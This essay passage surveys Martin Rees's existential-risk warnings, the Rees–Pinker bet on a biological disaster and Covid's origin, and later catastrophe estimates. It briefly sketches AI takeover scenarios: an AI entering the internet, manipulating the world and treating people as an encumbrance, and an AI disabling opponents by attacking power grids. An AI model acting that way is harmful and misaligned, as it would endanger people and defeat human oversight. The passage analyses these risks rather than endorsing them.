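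An undated copy of TED's page for Rees shows 2,914,928 views. The same site's copy of Bostrom's page shows 772,962, but TED's own page for Bostrom now shows 1,046,823, so the total for Rees is presumably higher by now too. TED's page for Deutsch, whose talk it has renamed *Chemical scum that dream of distant quasars*, shows 2,741,597. Glasp lists an undated count of 871,100 views for Rees on YouTube. These are large audiences for talks first given to 300 people. The counts don't show how many viewers were still watching at 8:11, when Rees turned from the cosmos to his warning.

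### Existential-risk research before and after 2005

In 2005 the study of existential risk consisted of a handful of books and papers by people working mostly on their own. Leslie's *The End of the World* was published in 1996. A review in *The Long View* focuses on the book's doomsday argument, which Leslie developed from Carter's idea. Bostrom thought the argument should not be applied to humanity's actual situation, and in 2002 he set out to classify the dangers.

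He divided existential disasters into four kinds. "Bangs" are sudden extinctions. In a "crunch", people survive but never regain or surpass their present level of technology. In a "shriek", a very advanced civilization arises but achieves only a small part of what was possible. In a "whimper", such a civilization arises but gradually loses everything of value. He ranked the bangs roughly by likelihood, with the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and nuclear war second. A badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, and an engineered germ, Rees's chief worry, came fifth.

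Bostrom still had a striking example of a dangerous germ. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mouse control accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. They published the work openly. This case illustrates better than any in Rees's talk his point that scientists normally cannot tell how their discoveries will be used.

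Bostrom found it surprising how little systematic work there was. He suggested this was because the subject was speculative and crossed too many disciplines, many of the worst risks came from technologies people had only begun to understand, and nobody likes to think about it. Universities soon began to fund such work. Shortly before TEDGlobal, Oxford had announced a new 21st Century School, endowed by the computer pioneer James Martin, to study issues such as climate change, technology and disease. The Future of Humanity Institute opened there later in 2005 with Bostrom as its director, and Oxford closed it in 2024.

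The school and Bostrom's interest both predated the conference, so the timing does not show that the conference played a part. Bostrom wrote the first version of his paper in 2001, two years before Rees's book came out. By May 2015, a MetaFilter post, *Trying to reduce the odds of a catastrophe by .0001%*, listed institutes in Oxford and Cambridge and two more in the United States.

The one in Cambridge, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, has a much closer connection with Rees, who founded it with the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. Riley, in *Huw Price*, dates the founding to 2012. Price, Rees and Tallinn's *Existential Risk* (2014), which announced a public lecture by the three that February, gives the center's goal as bringing "a fraction of humanity's talents to bear" on long-term survival. It adds that the greatest threats may come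 from technology, which had been Rees's theme in Oxford. The center brings together people from several fields to work on such threats, which is close to what Rees had asked for there when he called for "latter-day counterparts" of Joseph Rotblat.

In CSER's *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, Price traces his involvement to a taxi he shared in Copenhagen with Tallinn, who thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving artificial intelligence as from heart disease or cancer. Price later took him to dinner at Trinity College, which Rees headed until 2012. The talk did not bring Price and Tallinn together, and Rees was already convinced that such risks were serious.

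His influence on other people is harder to trace to the 17-minute talk, because he was making the same case elsewhere. In April 2005 he gave the last of three lectures at Cornell titled "Science and Survival in the 21st Century", which The Cornell Daily Sun covered. Anyone in the field who knew his argument could have got it from the lectures, the book, the newspapers or Rees himself. Only Bostrom's response clearly followed the talk, and even he cited a figure from the book that was not in the talk.

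The Cambridge center studied existential risk, a worse danger than the one Rees had put at even odds. Its executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, told the journalist Richard Sergay in *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* that an existential risk is one that "might wipe out humanity". The center outlasted its counterpart in Oxford, and in 2023 Cambridge made it part of a new Institute for Technology and Humanity.

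## How the warnings have fared since

Rees made one forecast precise enough to check. In his 2003 book, he bet $1,000 that bioterror or bioerror would kill a million people by 2020. No one accepted until 2017, when the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker took the bet for $400, with the winnings going to charity. Pinker had written two books on the long decline of violence, poverty and disease, and he thought that people who follow the news get too dark a picture of the world.

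### The bet with Steven Pinker

Pinker accepted the bet on Long Bets, a website where people stake money on long-range predictions. Rees wins if a single biological attack or accident causes a million casualties. They must all occur within six months, and that period must begin by the end of 2020. Casualties include people who need hospital treatment, so Rees can win this version more easily than the one in his book, which required a million deaths.

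Rees's argument on the site is close to what he said in Oxford. He wrote that by 2020, thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological catastrophe. He expected countries to enforce any rules about as well as they enforce drug laws. The science writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both men, quoted the argument in the Spectator in December 2024.

Pinker answered that pessimism is good for a commentator's reputation, because pessimists seem responsible and optimists seem naive. He said predictions of doom are easy to make and have all been wrong. In *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021), an article the two men wrote for the New Statesman, he gave the example of the Y2K bug, a date error that some people expected to cripple the world's computers in January 2000. He also cited past biological attacks. The Rajneeshee cult made 751 people ill in Oregon in 1984 without killing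 anyone, and the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five. He argued that few people want senseless destruction, and that only a fraction of those have the skill and discipline to engineer a germ.

Y2K is a poor example, since programmers spent years fixing the bug before it could do much harm. The point about skill and motive is better. It uses the same multiplication as Rees's warning about a lone fanatic, but with smaller numbers. However, it applies only to terrorism, because a laboratory accident doesn't require anyone who wants destruction, and the people most likely to cause one already have the skill.

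Rees replied that a long trend of improvement can create false confidence. An investor can gain a little every year and then lose everything in a day, and most of the risk in biotechnology also comes from rare extreme events. Pinker agreed that such events are not astronomically unlikely.

The terms also favored Pinker. When Rees first offered the bet, it had about 18 years to run, and betting on the disaster at equal stakes made sense only for someone who thought it at least as likely as not. If a constant risk adds up to 50 percent over 18 years, the chance of a disaster in the last three and a half years is 1 − 0.5^(3.5/18), or about 13 percent. So by 2017, even someone who shared Rees's original view should have preferred Pinker's side, unless they thought the danger was rising very quickly.

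### Covid-19 and the result

Covid-19 easily passed the bet's threshold. Ridley gives at least half a million confirmed deaths by the end of June 2020 and another 1.4 million by December. But Rees had worded the bet to exclude natural pandemics, and Pinker would not have accepted it otherwise. The two agreed that Rees would win if the virus came from a laboratory and Pinker would win if it passed to people from animals.

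The bet came due in the first week of January 2021. Most experts then favored an animal origin, but Rees and Pinker agreed by email to put off the decision because they could not dismiss a leak from the Wuhan Institute of Virology. By June they were glad they had waited. The journalist Nicholas Wade had made a case for a leak, noting that the institute did experiments that can make viruses more dangerous and that nobody had found an animal source. President Biden had given American intelligence agencies 90 days to report on the virus's origin. Rees and Pinker wrote that most experts still thought an animal origin more likely, and that they might never settle the bet. They took some comfort in that, because proof of a leak would give an angry public a villain and could turn people against science.

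Ridley thinks Rees won. He points out that the year before the outbreak, Wuhan scientists were party to a plan to insert a furin cleavage site, a feature that helps a virus enter human cells, into a bat virus from the same group as SARS. In 2019 a virus from that group with such a site appeared for the first time, in Wuhan. The coincidence is striking, but DARPA, the American defense research agency, turned down the grant proposal for the plan, and nobody has shown that anyone did the work.

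In 2022 Rees and Pinker agreed on a test for their bet. Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two of 11 listed public health agencies had said that Covid more likely than not began with a laboratory leak. Pinker (2024) explained in *Betting men* that they took the test from the forecasting site Metaculus because their bet had been too vague and needed a fixed criterion and a deadline. The Metaculus question, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020), resolved as "No", so Pinker won.

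The test measured what health agencies were willing to say, and silence counted in Pinker's favor. Shortly before the deadline, Ridley went through the list and found that most of the agencies had expressed no view, one no longer existed, and the Chinese one was unlikely to blame a Chinese laboratory. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a "Yes" only a 1 percent chance. Yet Pinker told Ridley that he put the chance of a laboratory leak, the event he had bet against, at 0.6, and Rees had also come to think a leak was more likely than not.

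The origin of COVID-19 is still unsettled. In January 2025 the CIA judged, with low confidence, that a laboratory origin was more likely, after a new analysis of intelligence it already had. Fortune (2025) reported that the agency still considered both origins plausible. That June, an expert group convened by the World Health Organization said that most scientific data favored an animal origin, but it had never obtained the data it needed to assess a laboratory accident, according to ASCP's *WHO Expert Group Unable To Determine Consensus Answer On COVID-19's Origin* (2025). Pinker has therefore won under the rules the two men chose, but nobody knows who would win under the original wording.

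Covid's origin, if known, would be better evidence about Rees's judgment than the result of the bet. Suppose, using invented figures, that Rees's view in 2003 implied a 50 percent chance of such a disaster by 2020 and Pinker's implied 5 percent. If Covid came from animals, Pinker's view fits what happened better, but only by about two to one (95 to 50). If it came from a laboratory, Rees's view fits better by ten to one.

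Covid tested another of Rees's warnings. He said in his 2014 lecture that English villages kept functioning when the Black Death halved their populations, but that modern societies could break down as soon as hospitals overflowed, while the death rate was still a fraction of one percent. Hospitals overflowed in Lombardy, New York and Delhi in 2020 and 2021, but society did not break down in any of those places. Rich and poor societies both proved tougher than he had feared, though a disease that killed more people of working age would be a harder test.

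### Other people's odds

Several later estimates of the century's dangers come with more explanation than Rees gave for his. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. He put the risk from AI that does not share human values at one in ten, from engineered pandemics at one in thirty, from nuclear war at one in a thousand, and from all natural disasters together at one in ten thousand. The low figure for natural disasters is consistent with Rees's claim that the extra danger comes from people. Ord's figures are also personal judgments, and Deutsch's objection to putting odds on the future applies equally to them.

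The Forecasting Research Institute collected such judgments more systematically in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to the institute's *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), the participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. They made forecasts alone, discussed them within their own group, worked in mixed teams, and then read another team's arguments. The organizers rewarded accuracy on questions that would be settled within a few years. Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 in time to award a prize, so on the long-range questions the organizers rewarded persuasive arguments and good guesses about what other participants would say.

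The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. The median expert gave a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and a 6 percent chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9 percent and 1 percent. Months of argument did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer. Experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 3 percent, and superforecasters put it at 0.38 percent.

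Both groups had underestimated how fast AI would improve. In a 2025 review of the tournament's short-range questions, the institute reported that superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6 percent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The mistake is a reason to trust the very low figures less, although people can misjudge the speed of a technology and still be right about its danger.

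In 2026, Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at the AI company Anthropic, gave a much higher figure. He said there was more than a 10 percent chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade, according to *A Scientist From The Early 2000s Predicted Humanity's Odds Of Surviving* (Yetman, 2026).

| Source of estimate | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rees, 2003 | Severe setback to civilization | To 2100 | At least 50% |
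| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | Next 100 years | About 17% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | More than 10% of people die within five years | To 2100 | 20% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | More than 10% of people die within five years | To 2100 | 9% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Human extinction | To 2100 | 6% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction | To 2100 | 1% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Next 10 years | More than 10% |

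Rees has the highest number in the table, but he isn't necessarily the most pessimistic, because he was estimating the chance of something milder than extinction. For example, he thought in 2003 that the nuclear threat alone carried about an even chance of a severe setback this century, while Ord gives it one chance in a thousand of an existential catastrophe. Much of that 500-fold gap arises because people would survive a nuclear war and rebuild.

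The estimates also cover different periods. If Hubinger's 10 percent applied separately to each decade until 2100, the total risk would be 1 − 0.9^7.4, or about 54 percent. But the total would be much lower if the danger were concentrated in the next few years.

Hubinger's figure is too high to be consistent with either of the tournament's figures for extinction by 2100, since those include the possibility of everyone dying because of AI by 2036. Rees never said how many deaths a severe setback involves, so his estimate may or may not conflict with the tournament's figures for catastrophe. If a setback has to kill as many people as a full nuclear war, his 50 percent is far above even the experts' 20 percent. The estimates may be compatible if a long collapse of trade and electricity also counts.

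In September 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), calling most of the doom scenarios "preposterous", beginning with the one in which an AI told to make paperclips uses human bodies as raw material. He also wrote that bets should be about verifiable predictions, not about persuading an audience. His bet with Rees had also looked verifiable, but when the million casualties occurred, there was no agreement on their cause.

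### From rogue robots to failing networks

In his 2014 TED talk, *Can we prevent the end of the world?*, Rees stated the odds he had left out of his 2005 talk, "a 50 percent chance of a severe setback". He then discussed extinction separately, asking the audience to compare a disaster that kills 90 percent of humanity with one that kills everyone. He called the second incomparably worse, rather than 10 percent worse as some people would say, because it would also prevent billions of years of further evolution. He said that we should not accept even a one-in-a-billion risk of it.

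This is a clearer argument for caring about the far future than he gave in 2005, but the limit is almost impossible to apply. Rees admitted as much that November, when he said he would feel uncomfortable telling a congressional committee he was sure that a new physics experiment had less than a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster. He also warned of "the hidden cost of saying no", since a forbidden experiment might have led to something valuable.

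Rees had barely mentioned AI in Oxford, but in the 2014 talk he described it as a science-fiction nightmare that might come true by 2050, with "dumb robots going rogue" or a network developing a mind of its own. In the November lecture he imagined a computer that got into the internet, manipulated the rest of the world and treated people as an encumbrance, but he did not say how likely this was. He noted that the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Demis Hassabis already wanted guidelines for their field, while the roboticist Rodney Brooks thought the concern was misguided.

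His general outlook had hardly changed by the time he published *On the Future* in 2018. In a Sunday Times interview excerpted by CSER, he said we would be lucky to escape "at least some catastrophic setbacks" this century. That is no more hopeful than even odds, although he may have meant less severe setbacks than the single one he had in mind in 2003.

Rees now leans toward skepticism about AI. Digital Science's *TL;DR Shorts* reports that he finds the hype exaggerated, and he told the podcast Keen On America that he was "very skeptical" of a takeover by machines. He worries instead that the networks behind electricity and the internet will fail because of a malfunction or an attack, and that society could collapse within "two or three days". In the same interview, he said the prospect of a catastrophe in the next 10 or 20 years was "perhaps higher than it's ever been".

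Rees expressed this view in the House of Lords in June 2026, during a debate on AI regulation. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, speaks of human extinction, but Rees (2026) said in *AI Regulation Bill* that this "may be an exaggeration". He was more concerned that a breakdown or sabotage of power grids, satellite navigation and the internet could cascade around the world. He thought this harder to regulate than nuclear weapons because building a bomb requires large, conspicuous facilities and making "rogue viruses" does not.

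Rees explains why networks are fragile, but gives much less reason for dismissing an AI takeover. The two dangers also overlap. The rogue computer in his 2014 lecture did its damage by getting into the internet, and an AI could begin disabling its opponents by attacking the power grid.

Rees also does not think that machines will always be inferior to people. *Martin Rees*, by Faggella, summarizes an interview in which Rees described humanity as a stepping stone to artificial minds that would design their own successors. To Rees, squandering that future would be worse than losing our species. In *Curtains For Us All?* he expects the posthuman era to begin with pioneers on Mars, out of reach of earthly regulators, who alter their genes or perhaps download themselves into machines. Many people who fear AI would consider the replacement of humanity a catastrophe in itself, but for Rees that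 would depend on what replaced it.

### Who has the means

Rees has changed his mind less about biology. He told Physics Today in 2026 that "a lone person in a lab can create a pathogen", and he still didn't know how to remove that risk without intrusive surveillance (Feder, 2026, *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats*). But he has pushed back his timetable. On Long Bets he had expected thousands or even millions of people to be able to cause a biological catastrophe by 2020, whereas in the 2014 TED talk he expected millions to be able to do so "within a few decades".

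The techniques have become cheaper and more powerful. The first draft of the human genome came from a $3 billion project, and by 2021 sequencing a genome cost less than $1,000. In 2011 researchers in the Netherlands and the United States showed they could make H5N1 bird flu more virulent and more transmissible. The American government stopped funding such experiments in 2014, a limited version of the relinquishment Bill Joy had wanted, but relaxed the ban in 2017. In 2018 a Canadian team reported that it had built the extinct horsepox virus from scratch, which implied that someone could build smallpox the same way. Trained scientists in proper laboratories did all of this work, so it doesn't show how many other people could do the same.

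AI might close that gap, but the evidence so far is incomplete. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. It is therefore uncertain how much damage an unskilled attacker could do with such a model, and whether defenders, who can use it to repair their software, would benefit more than attackers. In biology, *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, November 2026) showed that general-purpose models can design new proteins, which usually requires specialized software. Laboratory tests found signs that some of the proteins attached to their intended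 targets, although specialized models had helped to supply the sequences and choose the candidates. A protein that attaches to its target is a long way from a virus that spreads between people, and the experiment did not test whether someone without training could make either.
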